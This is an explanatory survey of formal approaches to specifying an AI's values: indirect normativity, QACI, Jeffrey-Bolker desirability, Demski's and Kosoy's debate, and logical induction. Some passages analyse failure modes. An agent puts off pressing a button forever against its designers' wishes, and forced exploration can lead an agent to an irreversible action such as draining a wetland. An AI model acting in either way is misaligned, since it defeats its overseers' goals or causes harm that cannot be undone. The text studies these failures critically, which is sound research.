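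The agent doesn't have to compute U, only estimate it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares U to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which is easy to define but infeasible to count. Mathematicians can still estimate that number very well using the prime number theorem, which implies that roughly one in every 9 × 10²⁹ whole numbers below the limit is prime. The agent would need similar shortcuts for U. It would have to guess what a person would conclude after deliberating for far longer than any human life, in circumstances that no human has experienced. Christiano hoped that some of these guesses would be easy. People can already predict that U would count torture as bad, so an agent that reasons as well as people do could predict it too.

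If the hypothetical person finishes, U is the output of a program that halts, so it is computable, though it takes a lot of computation. She might never finish if she waits for a program on T that runs forever. The definition could cancel anything that takes more than a million years, but Christiano wants her to be able to run arbitrarily long programs eventually, and any fixed limit would prevent that. A commenter suggested letting T consult a halting oracle. She could then check whether each program halts before running it, but results computed with such an oracle are in general only limit-computable, so the proposal would have the kind of value that Demski describes.

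The main objection is that the agent may learn almost nothing about U from an exact definition of it. A commenter on *formalizing value extrapolation* illustrated this with a cryptographic hash, a short code that is easy to calculate from some data but practically impossible to turn back into the data. Suppose the designers give the agent only a hash of the brain data, and the definition of H begins with an exhaustive search for the data that match it. H is the same model as before, so U is the same number. The designers can still predict that U counts torture as bad, because they know whose brain the hash came from. But an agent with only the formal definition cannot predict this unless it can break the hash.

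One reply in the discussion was that the agent could notice how well people predict one another and then copy their reasoning or simply ask them. The objector answered that the agent would need a usable model of a person before it could copy anyone's reasoning, and that nobody knows how to state formally what it should ask about torture. He admitted having no strong argument against an agent that starts from the unhashed data, but he found it implausible that such an agent would succeed with the computing power it would have at first.

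The hash example shows that two definitions of the same number can differ enormously in how easy the number is to guess, but not that indirect normativity must fail. Because of this difference, the agent needs some way to treat facts about the physical world, such as whose brain the designers scanned, as evidence about a mathematical quantity. Christiano called this the sketchy part of his proposal. If the agent assumes, as AIXI does, that its environment comes from a random program, it might conclude that it lives in a simulation whose makers have their own motives, and then draw quite different conclusions about U.

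Other objections concern the deliberation itself. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that the modelling choices are hidden value judgements. A model that leaves out hunger might think more clearly but also lose some of the sympathy its ethics depends on. Christiano adds that a person who finds herself with an infinitely powerful computer would soon realise that her situation is hypothetical, which might change her views about the moral importance of hypothetical people.

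Christiano later proposed a version meant to make the guessing easier. It defines utility through a kind of prediction the agent has to make anyway, about people who live in the real world under the AI's protection and can pass the decision on to their future selves. But people in a possible future may not want to report that it went wrong if their answer would lead the AI to choose a different future in which they would never exist.

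### The question-answer counterfactual interval

The question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, defines a goal by what a real person would have written. Suppose the conservation user opened a file with a question on Monday and saved a file with her answer on Friday. The goal refers to the answer she would have saved if Monday's file had contained a different question, such as how many beetle species one otter species is worth. If her answers can include further questions to be answered in another week like this one, many short intervals add up to a long deliberation.

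QACI needs a mathematical way to find the two files in a complete description of the world, though it does not need a brain model. In *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, a function called a carver splits a world into a piece of data and everything else. It also gives rules for putting different data in the same place and for extracting the corresponding data from other worlds. Most ways of carving would return garbage in other worlds. The hope is that the same carving for question and answer works often enough for the sensible results to outweigh the noise.

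Leake and Persson develop the mathematics more fully in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, and believe they have filled in most of the critical details. They did the work at Orthogonal, a research organisation that has described QACI as its best candidate for a goal that would lead to good worlds if an AI pursued it.

Supporters point out that the interval lies in the past, where the AI cannot tamper with it. A critic replied that the same files could occur elsewhere in the universe, for instance where someone had staged the scene to influence the AI. Once the AI has found the right person, predicting her answer to an unfamiliar question is like any other prediction about human behaviour. Finding her is harder, because the definition has to distinguish the real Monday and Friday from every imitation.

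## Valuing propositions instead of whole worlds

In the theories described so far, the user's utility function assigns a number to every complete history, and the agent values an option by averaging those numbers. For the button user, no algorithm can compute this function. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a theory that doesn't require the agent to value complete histories. A Jeffrey agent assigns a value, called desirability, directly to a proposition such as "someone presses the button this week".

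### The averaging rule

The propositions form a Boolean algebra, which means that if A and B are in the collection, so are "not A", "A and B" and "A or B". Each proposition has a probability, and each one that the agent considers possible also has a desirability. If A and B cannot both be true, the numbers must satisfy this rule:

Des(A or B) = [P(A) × Des(A) + P(B) × Des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Suppose the conservation user thinks there is a 0.3 chance that otters return to the river and stay, which has a desirability of 40, and a 0.1 chance that they return and die out, which has a desirability of 8. The desirability of "the otters return" is then (0.3 × 40 + 0.1 × 8) / 0.4 = 32. This is the value she should expect if she learns that the otters have returned but not whether they will stay.

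The desirability of a proposition depends on beliefs as well as wants. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, illustrates this with a refreshing swim with friends, which the statistician Leonard Savage had used as an example of a final outcome. The swimmer might get cramp and might then drown, so the value of the swim depends on how likely these things are. In the version of the theory that the mathematician Ethan Bolker axiomatised, every proposition can be divided into more specific ones, if only by adding how some coin would land, so no proposition describes a complete world.

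### What a user's preferences determine

An agent might try to work out a user's probabilities and desirabilities from the way she ranks propositions. Her ranking has to be complete, transitive and continuous, and it has to satisfy two further axioms:

- Averaging: if A and B cannot both be true and she prefers A to B, she ranks "A or B" strictly between them. If she likes A and B equally, she likes "A or B" just as much.
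- Impartiality: suppose she likes A and B equally, and likes C either more or less than those two, where no two of the three can be true together. If she is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", she stays indifferent when any other proposition incompatible with A and B takes the place of C.

Impartiality gives a test for whether A and B are equally probable. Suppose A and B each have a desirability of 10 and C has 40, with probabilities of 0.1 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C. Then "A or C" has a desirability of 25 and "B or C" has 20, because B is more probable than A and so lowers the average more. The user would be indifferent between them only if A and B were equally probable, and whether she is indifferent shouldn't depend on which C the agent asks about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* quotes Jeffrey's admission that "The axiom is there because we need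 it". Broome finds it unsatisfactory that explaining the axiom presupposes the averaging formula, which the axioms are supposed to establish, but adds that one of Savage's axioms has the same fault.

Averaging requires less of a user than von Neumann and Morgenstern's second axiom, which covers gambles with any chances. Broome points out that some of these gambles are causally impossible. To rank every gamble, a user may have to imagine that a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather, which it can't. Under Jeffrey's theory, she can keep her actual beliefs about what causes what. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* argues that the theory suits an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. The agent can have beliefs about its own future actions, and it doesn't have to rank things it considers impossible.

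Bolker (1966), in *Functions resembling quotients of measures*, proved the theorem behind Jeffrey's model, and Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, set out what it implies for the model. If a user's ranking satisfies the axioms on a suitable algebra, there are probabilities and desirabilities that obey the averaging rule and reproduce the ranking. The "quotient" in the first title is the desirability. Probability times desirability adds up over incompatible propositions, as probability does, and dividing this product by the probability gives the desirability. The proof is hard, and Steele and Stefánsson (2020), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, know of no student-friendly introduction to it.

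However, the ranking doesn't determine a single set of probabilities. Two users could both value a press at 1 and no press at 0, while the first thinks the chance that anyone ever presses the button is 1/2 and the second thinks it is 3/4. Suppose they agree on how likely everything else is given a press, and given no press. Then, given any proposition, the second user's odds of a press are three times the first user's. Tripling all the odds doesn't change their order, so the two users rank every proposition identically. An agent that saw only their rankings could not tell them apart, even though only the second user thinks a press is more probable than no press.

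Bolker's uniqueness theorem describes all such cases. Desirabilities can change to

Des′(A) = [a × Des(A) + b] / [c × Des(A) + d]

if the probabilities change to P′(A) = P(A) × [c × Des(A) + d] and ad − bc is positive. The new probabilities must also be positive and give a total of 1. The two button users are the case a = 3/2, b = 0, c = 1 and d = 1/2. Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, by contrast, only the zero and unit of utility are free.

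This matters to an agent that wants to correct a user's mistaken beliefs while keeping her values, because it must first separate the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two remedies. James Joyce would add judgements about which of two propositions is more probable, and Richard Bradley would add conditional propositions of the form "if A, then B". The probabilities are also unique if desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, but the button user's lie between 0 and 1. Joyce does not see non-unique probabilities as a defect, since he doubts that reasonable conditions on preferences alone should determine what someone believes. A commenter on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* observed that a theorist can skip Bolker's theorem by taking the averaging rule as an axiom, alongside the axioms of probability. These axioms are enough for an agent that already has probabilities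 and desirabilities.

A high desirability doesn't always make an action the right choice. Broome describes a prisoners' dilemma against a twin who thinks as you do. You each get 5 if both act nice and 1 if both act nasty. If only one acts nasty, that one gets 7 and the other gets 0. If the twin has a 90% chance of matching your choice, acting nice has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and acting nasty has 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But your choice doesn't affect the twin's, and whatever the twin does, you get more by acting nasty. Broome concludes that the theory may fail as a theory of decision but works well as a theory of valuation, because learning that you were going to act nice would be good news. An agent could therefore use desirabilities to represent what the user values and a different rule to choose actions. The distinction makes no difference in the plain button problem, because pressing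 the button causes the press.

### Updating the value of the button

Suppose the chance that the first press comes on day t is 1/2^(t+1), so 1/4 on day one, 1/8 on day two and so on, which leaves a 1/2 chance that nobody ever presses. A press at any time has a desirability of 1, and never pressing has a desirability of 0. The agent's situation therefore has a desirability of 1/2 at the start.

After n days without a press, a later press has a remaining probability of 1/2^(n+1), and no press ever still has 1/2. By the averaging rule, the desirability of the situation is

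(1/2^(n+1)) / (1/2^(n+1) + 1/2) = 1/(2ⁿ + 1)

This gives 1/2 at the start, then 1/3, 1/5 and 1/9 after one, two and three days.

These numbers also fit together from one day to the next. On the first morning there is a 1/4 chance of a press that day, worth 1, and a 3/4 chance of none, after which the situation is worth 1/3. The average is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, as it should be. If a day ends without a press, the agent can replace its current figure d with d/(2 − d), which turns 1/2 into 1/3 and 1/3 into 1/5. It never has to examine an infinite history, although the utility function on such histories is as uncomputable as before. (Bolker's conditions also require other propositions in the algebra, such as the results of coin tosses, so that "nobody ever presses" can be divided further.)

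The proposition "I press the button today" has a desirability of 1, which is higher than the value of waiting on any day, so an agent that assigns these values presses the button at once.

### Demski's case against utility functions

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Demski uses such a calculation to argue against a view he calls reductive utility. On that view, utility is a computable function of worlds, where a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe. If the universe consists of quarks and the user cares about beauty, her utility function must therefore contain something that detects beauty in an arrangement of quarks.

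Demski would start from the agent's point of view instead. The agent's beliefs and values concern whatever it can think about, so tables and chairs are as basic as quarks. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have utility functions, even approximately, but much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions. An agent with such expectations only needs to update them coherently, as in the button example.

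Demski later acknowledged that he had combined three separate claims: beliefs can apply directly to events, values can too, and uncomputable utilities seem less strange once values apply directly to events. Someone could accept the first two and still think that every sensible utility function is computable. Demski also says that the button calculation does not solve the procrastination paradox, and that the expectations could still be extremely hard to compute if the prior is complicated.

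### Kosoy's objections

Kosoy agrees that an agent's values shouldn't depend on having the right physics from the start. But in her review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, she argues that Jeffrey's theory offers only a hint of a solution. A complete solution would specify the language in which the agent builds propositions and how observations change the desirability of those propositions, and it would include a proof about how well the resulting agent behaves.

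The objection about updating needs qualification. When an agent learns a proposition E that is already in its algebra, the new desirability of A is the old desirability of "A and E", as in the button calculation. The theory gives less help when the agent acquires a new concept. Suppose biologists discover that one of the conservation user's beetles is really two species. If the agent keeps its old value, the averaging rule requires the desirabilities of the more specific propositions to average out to that value, but it doesn't determine whether losing one of the two species is half as bad as losing both.

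An example illustrates her point about behaviour. Suppose each day of waiting brings a small extra benefit, and the agent is certain that it will press the button eventually, with a chance of 1/2ᵗ that the first press comes on day t. After any number of days without a press, it is still certain that one will come. Waiting therefore always looks better than pressing by the amount of the extra benefit, and the agent never presses. Its beliefs about itself are wrong but coherent, and the averaging rule gives it no reason to change them.

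Kosoy also doubts that Jeffrey's theory is necessary, since she thinks infra-Bayesian physicalism can handle changes in physics while keeping a utility function.

Her last objection is that uncomputable utility functions may rarely have computable expectations. With her random-program button, for instance, the expectation is the uncomputable number Ω. Demski's example therefore shows that computable expectations are possible, but not that an agent can rely on having them. Neither of them estimates how common such cases are, which would depend on which priors we consider realistic.

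### Whether utility functions are equally general

A commenter on Demski's essay argued that utility functions are reasonable and may be at least as general as Jeffrey's framework. In the button problem, the designer could define utility on two outcomes, "someone presses" and "nobody ever presses". The function is then trivial to compute, and the only difficulty is estimating the probabilities, which Jeffrey's agent also has to do.

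The two agents do behave identically in this case, since the desirability of any proposition equals the probability of a press given that proposition. Demski replied that an agent sees what happens each day, not whether a press ever comes, so its beliefs need a richer set of possibilities. He also asked how the commenter would redescribe a user who wants above all for a press to happen at some point but also cares how good each day is. He found it implausible that a convenient redescription would always exist.

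A utility function is easy to translate into Jeffrey's terms, because the desirability of a proposition is the expected utility given that it is true. Demski had heard that the reverse translation is possible by a highly non-constructive method, but he had not found the details. He suspects that the two frameworks describe the same agents when computation doesn't matter, and that Jeffrey's covers more of the agents that can be run as algorithms. He admits that he hasn't shown this in detail.

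In standard probability theory, the chance that a press ever comes must equal the sum of the chances of a first press on each day. Demski says that Jeffrey's framework can drop this requirement, because no agent can enforce it by checking finitely many beliefs. The averaging rule on its own does combine only finitely many propositions at a time, but Bolker's theorem assumes a continuity axiom that implies the requirement.

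Without that axiom, even the random-program button has computable desirabilities. Suppose a five-bit program clearly never halts. Its weight is 1/32, so Ω is at most 31/32, and the agent can coherently set the probability of a press at exactly 31/32. Let s be the probability of a press within n days. After n days without a press, the agent's probability that one will still come is (31/32 − s)/(1 − s), which it can compute. But if Ω is really 0.55, this probability falls only to about 0.93, while the correct one falls towards 0, so the agent remains confident of a press however long it waits.

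Dropping infinite sums also leaves the conservation assistant's problem unsolved. Jeffrey's probabilities still have to be coherent, so the assistant would have to know the model's outputs from the start. Another commenter objected that people often revise their probabilities just by thinking, whereas Jeffrey's agent starts with a prior and revises its probabilities only when it observes something. Demski's preferred version of his proposal therefore relaxes coherence as well, and takes the agent's expectations from the market prices of a logical inductor, which change as the inductor computes.

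## Estimating values with logical induction

A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises these probabilities day by day as it computes. Garrabrant and colleagues introduced them in *Logical Induction*. Unlike Jeffrey's agent, which has to be coherent from the start, a logical inductor only has to become coherent in the limit, so it can assign a probability to a claim about the conservation model's output long before anyone finishes running the model.

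### Sentences as shares

The probabilities are prices in an imaginary market. Each sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If a share in "the full run for project A ends with more than 40 species" costs 60 cents, the sentence has a probability of 0.6.

Information enters the market through a deductive process, a program that publishes a finite list of sentences each day and never withdraws any. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. An assignment of true or false to every sentence is plausible on a given day if it agrees with the list so far and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly. It can still contradict theorems that aren't on the list yet. Early on, some plausible assignments make it true that the model ends with 50 species, some make it true that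 it ends with 38, and some make both true.

A trader is a program that produces an order to buy and sell shares each day. On day n it may run for at most p(n) steps, where p is a fixed polynomial such as n³. Its order can depend on all prices so far, including that day's, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price can't cause a jump in the order.

Traders' purchases and sales must vary continuously with prices because sentences can refer to the market itself. For example, suppose a trader buys the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents" whenever its price is below 50 cents, and sells it otherwise. The sentence is true when the trader buys and false when the trader sells, so the trader profits at every price. A continuous trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must make no trade at some price in between, and the market can avoid losing to it by setting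 that price.

### The exploitation criterion

A trader's net worth is its cash plus the value of its shares, which depends on which sentences turn out to be true. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, considered on every day and under every truth assignment that was plausible on that day, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a logical inductor if no trader of the permitted kind exploits it.

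Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof appears on day t, some plausible assignments make all the trader's shares worthless, but its losses can't exceed t/2 dollars. After that, each share is certain to be worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day without limit.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose it buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. If the deductive process then publishes "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 under every plausible assignment. A trader could exploit a market that kept offering these prices, even if neither φ nor ψ were ever settled.

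The criterion weakens an older standard that a rational person's betting odds should never allow a bookmaker a guaranteed profit. A bookmaker who knows one theorem that the person doesn't can make such a profit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) summarises the weaker criterion as requiring that no polynomial-time strategy with finite risk tolerance can make unlimited profits. A logical inductor may still lose any finite amount to any trader, so most of its guarantees hold only eventually.

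### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm simulates all the permitted traders and chooses prices that they can't exploit. It lists every pair of a program and a polynomial, and runs each program for the number of steps its polynomial allows. If the program hasn't produced a valid order by then, the algorithm treats its order as empty. Every permitted trader appears on this list. The kth trader joins the market on day k, so the algorithm simulates only finitely many traders each day.

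The algorithm then makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It scales down the orders of a copy with budget b so that the copy can't lose more than b dollars under any plausible assignment. It then multiplies the orders of the kth trader's copy with budget b by 2^(−k−b) and adds the results into one combined order.

Finally, the algorithm looks for prices at which the combined order earns almost nothing. An adjustment rule could raise the price of every share the order buys and lower the price of every share it sells, while keeping all prices between $0 and $1. Because the orders change continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, any share the order still buys costs $1 and any share it still sells costs $0, so it can't profit under any assignment. The algorithm searches fractional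 prices until it finds a set at which the day's profit can't exceed 2^(−n) dollars. Over all days, the combined order therefore earns less than $1.

For example, suppose only two traders trade on a sentence. One has weight 1/4 and orders 0.8 − p shares at price p, while the other has weight 1/8 and orders 0.2 − p. The combined order is zero when (0.8 − p)/4 + (0.2 − p)/8 = 0, which gives p = 0.6. If the second trader keeps losing money on sentences like this one, the budgets shrink its orders and the price moves towards 0.8.

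Suppose some trader exploited these prices. Its losses would stay below some whole number of dollars b, so its copy with budget b could trade without restriction and make unlimited profits. The combined order would receive a fixed fraction of these profits, and the other copies could lose at most $2 in total after weighting, so the combined order would also make unlimited profits. This contradicts the fact that it earns less than $1.

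### What the theorems promise

The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy a share at 40, sell it at 60, and repeat this forever. The limiting prices are coherent, including those of sentences that the theory neither proves nor disproves.

Convergence alone is easy, since an algorithm could set every price to 0 and change it to 1 when a proof appears. A logical inductor also learns patterns before the proofs arrive. If an efficient program writes out a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, the price of φₙ on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if the deductive process takes vastly longer than n days to prove φₙ. Garrabrant and colleagues use the example of a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no proof covers all its inputs at once. The prices come to reflect this pattern on each new input before anyone could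 run the program on it. If exactly one sentence in each of a sequence of groups is true, the prices within each group also come to add up to about $1, even while it is unclear which sentence is true.

Some sequences have no pattern that an efficient method can find. An example might be a sequence of claims that certain extremely distant digits of π are 7. If no efficient method can pick out a subsequence in which these claims are true more or less often than one time in ten, the prices of new claims approach 10 cents. A calibration theorem also applies to sequences of sentences that the theory can prove or disprove. If infinitely many of these sentences are priced at about 80 cents on their day, and the proportion of those that are true converges, it converges to about 80%.

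That proportion may never converge. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the sentences in each block are all true or all false depending on a distant digit of π chosen for that block. A price of 50 cents is right for each sentence, but each block is longer than all the earlier ones combined, so when a block ends, most of the sentences so far share its truth value. An inductor that gives the right probabilities can therefore look badly calibrated on most days. A stronger result guarantees that the average error goes to zero when the outcome of each prediction becomes available before the next one is due.

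Non-dogmatism is the property that any sentence the theory can't settle has a limiting price strictly between $0 and $1. A trader with $1 could buy one share for up to 50 cents, another if the price falls below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. If the price of an unrefuted sentence went to 0, this trader would collect infinitely many shares for a total of $1, and there would always be a plausible assignment that made each of them worth $1. The theorem guarantees that the limiting price isn't at either extreme, but not that it is near the truth.

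None of these theorems usefully limits how long an inductor may take to learn a pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function gives, for every theorem and every margin, a day by which the theorem's price will be within that margin of $1. Such a function would let us decide whether any given sentence of arithmetic is provable, which no algorithm can do. We would search for a proof while watching for a price that was still outside some margin after that margin's deadline. One of the two searches would always succeed, because by non-dogmatism an unprovable sentence has a limiting price below $1.

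A worse problem for the conservation assistant is that a market remains a logical inductor even if its prices on any finite number of days are replaced with arbitrary ones. The prices could all be 0 on the day the assistant has to choose a project. The theorems about patterns also concern infinite sequences of questions, while the assistant has a single question about two projects. They help only if that question belongs to a family of similar ones, such as runs of the same model on other starting data, and only after enough questions in that family have come up.

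Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical. Checking a candidate set of prices for 100 sentences by brute force would require going through up to 2¹⁰⁰ assignments of truth values. The construction does show that a computable algorithm can satisfy the logical induction criterion and therefore have all the properties that follow from it.

### Expected values

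An agent needs expected values as well as probabilities. A logically uncertain variable is a formula that, according to the theory, exactly one number satisfies. Examples are "the number of species at the end of the full run for project A in a wet climate, divided by 100" and "1 if the twin prime conjecture is true and 0 otherwise". The number can be unknown, and there doesn't have to be an algorithm that computes it, so the button user's utility is also a logically uncertain variable.

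For a variable X between 0 and 1, the inductor's expected value on day n is

Eₙ(X) = (1/n) × Σ Pₙ("X > i/n")

where i runs from 0 to n − 1 and Pₙ is the price on day n. It is the average price of n sentences, each saying that X exceeds a certain threshold. On day 4, for example, the prices might be:

| Sentence | Price |
|---|---|
| X > 0 | 0.9 |
| X > 1/4 | 0.7 |
| X > 1/2 | 0.4 |
| X > 3/4 | 0.1 |

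The expected value is then (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.1)/4 = 2.1/4 = 0.525. With only four thresholds, the formula in effect rounds X up to the next quarter, so if the four prices are coherent, the true average could be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.525. By day 1,000, this rounding adds at most 0.001.

An average of prices always lies between 0 and 1. If we instead divided the range into intervals, multiplied the probability of each by a value within it, and added the results, the total could exceed 1. This is because an inductor that hasn't yet learned that X has only one value might give high prices to several intervals at once.

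Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these expected values converge, and that the expected value of a weighted sum approaches the weighted sum of the expected values. Suppose the inductor's expected values for project A are 0.44 in a wet climate and 0.10 in a dry one, and the assistant still gives the two climates probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The expected value of the weighted total then approaches 0.7 × 0.44 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.338, or 33.8 species. The assistant's coarse model gave the same figure, but an inductor's figure would change as it computed more. As with single sentences, the theorems don't guarantee how accurate the figure is on a particular day.

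### Choosing an action

The logical inductor doesn't choose actions. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski suggests using a logically uncertain variable in place of a utility function. The simplest decision rule built on this idea, logical-inductor decision theory, fixes a bounded variable U as the utility and takes the action with the highest expected value of U, given that the agent takes it. Jeffrey's desirabilities are also conditional expectations.

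The agent finds them by dividing one price by another. Suppose the price of "the assistant funds the wetland today" is 0.5. Joining this sentence by "and" to each of the four threshold sentences, with U in place of X, gives four sentences with prices 0.45, 0.35, 0.2 and 0.05. Dividing these prices by 0.5 gives 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, and their average, 0.525, is the wetland's conditional expected value. If the forest's is 0.48, the assistant funds the wetland.

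This works badly for actions that the agent never takes. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that is certain it won't take an action has to divide zero by zero to find the action's conditional value. A logical inductor instead divides one tiny price by another. If "the assistant funds the forest today" has a price of 0.001, the price of "it does so and the result is good" could be 0.0001 or 0.0009. These prices differ by only 0.0008, but the difference changes the conditional probability of a good result from 0.1 to 0.9.

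Traders have no reason to correct the error. Someone who knows that the forest would turn out well could buy the second share, but it pays nothing on days when the assistant funds the wetland, which is every day. An estimate that is too low can therefore keep the agent from taking the action, and the agent never gets the evidence that would correct it. (Conditioning a logical inductor on a fixed sentence does give another logical inductor, over a theory with that sentence added. But the agent's condition, "I take this action today", refers to a different day each time, and on most days the theory will eventually refute it.)

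Demski and Garrabrant describe a related failure in an agent that uses proofs instead of prices. It can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. It looks for a proof of a statement such as "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". If it finds one in which the $5 looks better, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10. If it found a proof of this statement, it would take the $5, which would make the first half true. The second half would also be true, because logicians count any "if" statement with a false condition as true. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, and by Löb's theorem, a theory that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. Given enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

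One remedy for an agent that uses prices is to force it to explore. Suppose the assistant funds the forest on 1% of days, whatever the prices are, and nobody can predict which days. If the forest turns out well 90% of the time, a share in "the assistant funds the forest today and the result is good" should cost about 0.9 cents. At a price of 0.1 cents, a trader could buy one every day and gain 0.8 cents a day on average, so the price can't stay that low. The exploration has to be unpredictable because if traders could tell that it wouldn't happen on a given day, the conditional value for that day would again be a ratio of two tiny prices.

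Exploring loses value when the other action is worse. If it is worse by 0.3, exploring on 1% of days loses 0.003 a day on average. The agent can reduce this loss by exploring less often over time, for example with probability 1/n on day n. It then still explores infinitely many times, but the average loss per day goes to 0.

Irreversible actions are a more serious problem. Suppose one option is to drain the wetland permanently. An agent that tries this with 1% probability each day has about a 97% chance of doing it within a year. The 1/n schedule only delays this, because any schedule of independent trials that is certain to go on forever will eventually try the irreversible action. Draining the wetland is a trap, a situation whose losses cannot be repaired by later learning. If the agent stops exploring after finitely many trials, it may avoid the trap but be left with a wrong estimate of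 some harmless action.

### Putting off the button forever

In the plain button problem, an agent that has any doubt it will press the button later presses it immediately. But in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski concedes that if delay brings some real benefit, an agent based on logical induction could put off pressing the button forever while always expecting to press it eventually.

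Suppose that each morning the agent values pressing the button that day at 0.9, pressing it later at 1 and never pressing it at 0. Let S be the sentence "the agent presses the button some day", and suppose the price of S settles at 97 cents. Waiting is then worth about 0.97 and pressing now is worth 0.9, so the agent waits every day. It never presses the button, so S is false and the user gets the worst possible outcome.

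For each day, the deductive process will eventually publish that there was no press, but no finite list of such facts refutes S. If the theory can't prove that the agent never presses, then on every day some plausible assignments still make S true. A trader who sells S at 97 cents keeps the 97 cents if S is false but loses 3 cents if S is true. If it sells a share every day, its possible losses grow without limit, so it doesn't exploit the market, even though S is false. Non-dogmatism also prevents the price from falling to 0.

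S and all the published facts could be true together only if the press came after day 1, day 2 and every other ordinary day. The axioms of arithmetic allow this, because they also hold in number systems with extra, "nonstandard" numbers larger than all the ordinary ones. Demski compares the agent's belief that it will stop procrastinating to the logically consistent belief that such numbers exist. Suppose a program searches the days in order for a press, and there never is one. By a theorem about programs that never halt, the price of "the search succeeds within a million steps" goes to 0, and so does the price of success within any computable number of steps, however fast that number grows from day to day. The price of "the search succeeds" can still stay at 97 cents.

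One could ask for a reasoner that becomes certain of "there is never a press" as it sees more and more days without one. In 1964, Haim Gaifman proposed this standard for all universal claims. But Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable reasoner whose beliefs are coherent in the limit can meet it. Any such reasoner must therefore fail on some universal claims, though not necessarily on this one.

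The undecided sentence only partly explains the failure. In the example, the agent's valuation started afresh each morning, so the gain from another day's delay never shrank. This can't happen with a single bounded utility function, because a fixed daily gain would add up without limit. Suppose instead that the first press earns 1 − 1/t if it comes on day t. If the price of S has settled at 0.97, waiting is worth at most about 0.97. On day 34, pressing is worth 1 − 1/34, or about 0.971, so an agent that estimated this correctly would press. The same argument works for any limiting price below $1, and non-dogmatism guarantees such a price if S is false. To wait forever, the agent must also undervalue pressing now, which it might do because pressing would be an action it never takes.

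Forced exploration would end the delay. An agent that pressed at random with a probability of 1% each day would press after 100 days on average. But a good outcome would be luck, since it depends on the press being harmless, and the agent could not use what it learned later because only the first press matters.

Demski regards endless procrastination as an alignment problem because the people who built a system that procrastinates forever might strongly object to its reasoning, even though that reasoning is coherent by its own standards. He leaves open what feedback they could give to prevent it. In her review of the essay, Kosoy says that Demski seems to believe logical induction can supply the parts missing from Jeffrey's theory, but that he hasn't proved it.

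### Changing one's mind without new evidence

Under Bayes' rule, a reasoner changes her probabilities only when she learns that some proposition is true. Jeffrey thought this was too narrow. A birdwatcher who glimpses a shape at dusk may raise her probability that it is a bittern from 0.3 to 0.6 without being able to state any proposition she has learned for certain. Jeffrey's view, radical probabilism, allows opinions to change in this way, or through thought alone, as long as they meet some coherence conditions.

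In a logical inductor, the price of a claim about the conservation model can rise because a trader finished a calculation, even if the deductive process published nothing about the model that day. The main condition on such changes is that the inductor must not be able to foresee their direction. Suppose the claim's price is 60 cents today and the inductor expects it to be 80 cents in a hundred days. If such gaps kept occurring, a trader could repeatedly buy now and sell later. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor's expected value for a variable today comes to match what it expects that expected value to be later. They also prove a form of self-trust. Roughly, conditional on a sentence's later price being above 95 cents, the inductor gives the sentence a probability of at least 0.95 today.

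The self-trust theorem has to handle sentences about the prices themselves. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price on a certain later day is below 50 cents. Learning that the price will be 50 cents or more then shows that the sentence is false. The theorem avoids contradiction by using a gradual cut-off instead of a sharp one, which fits the rule that traders must respond to prices continuously.

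In the logical-induction version of his proposal, Demski applies the same freedom to values. An agent may revise its expected utilities in any way that traders can't easily exploit. The conservation user's estimate of how good the otters' return would be might rise from 32 to 36 after a week's reflection, even if she learned nothing new about otters. If an agent could already predict that rise and trusted her later judgement, it should use the higher figure now.

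These conditions restrict only what a reasoner expects of its own later opinions. The theorems assume that the inductor's later prices come from the same algorithm, so they don't cover a manipulated user or a machine that someone has tampered with. Self-trust also doesn't help the agent that puts off pressing the button forever. Once the price of "the button is pressed some day" has settled at 97 cents, the agent correctly expects it to stay there, even though the sentence is false.

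## Choosing with a set of probabilities

A logical inductor assigns a single probability to every sentence, even on days when nothing supports that number. When the evidence doesn't single out one probability, an agent could instead keep every distribution that fits the evidence and use the whole set to choose.

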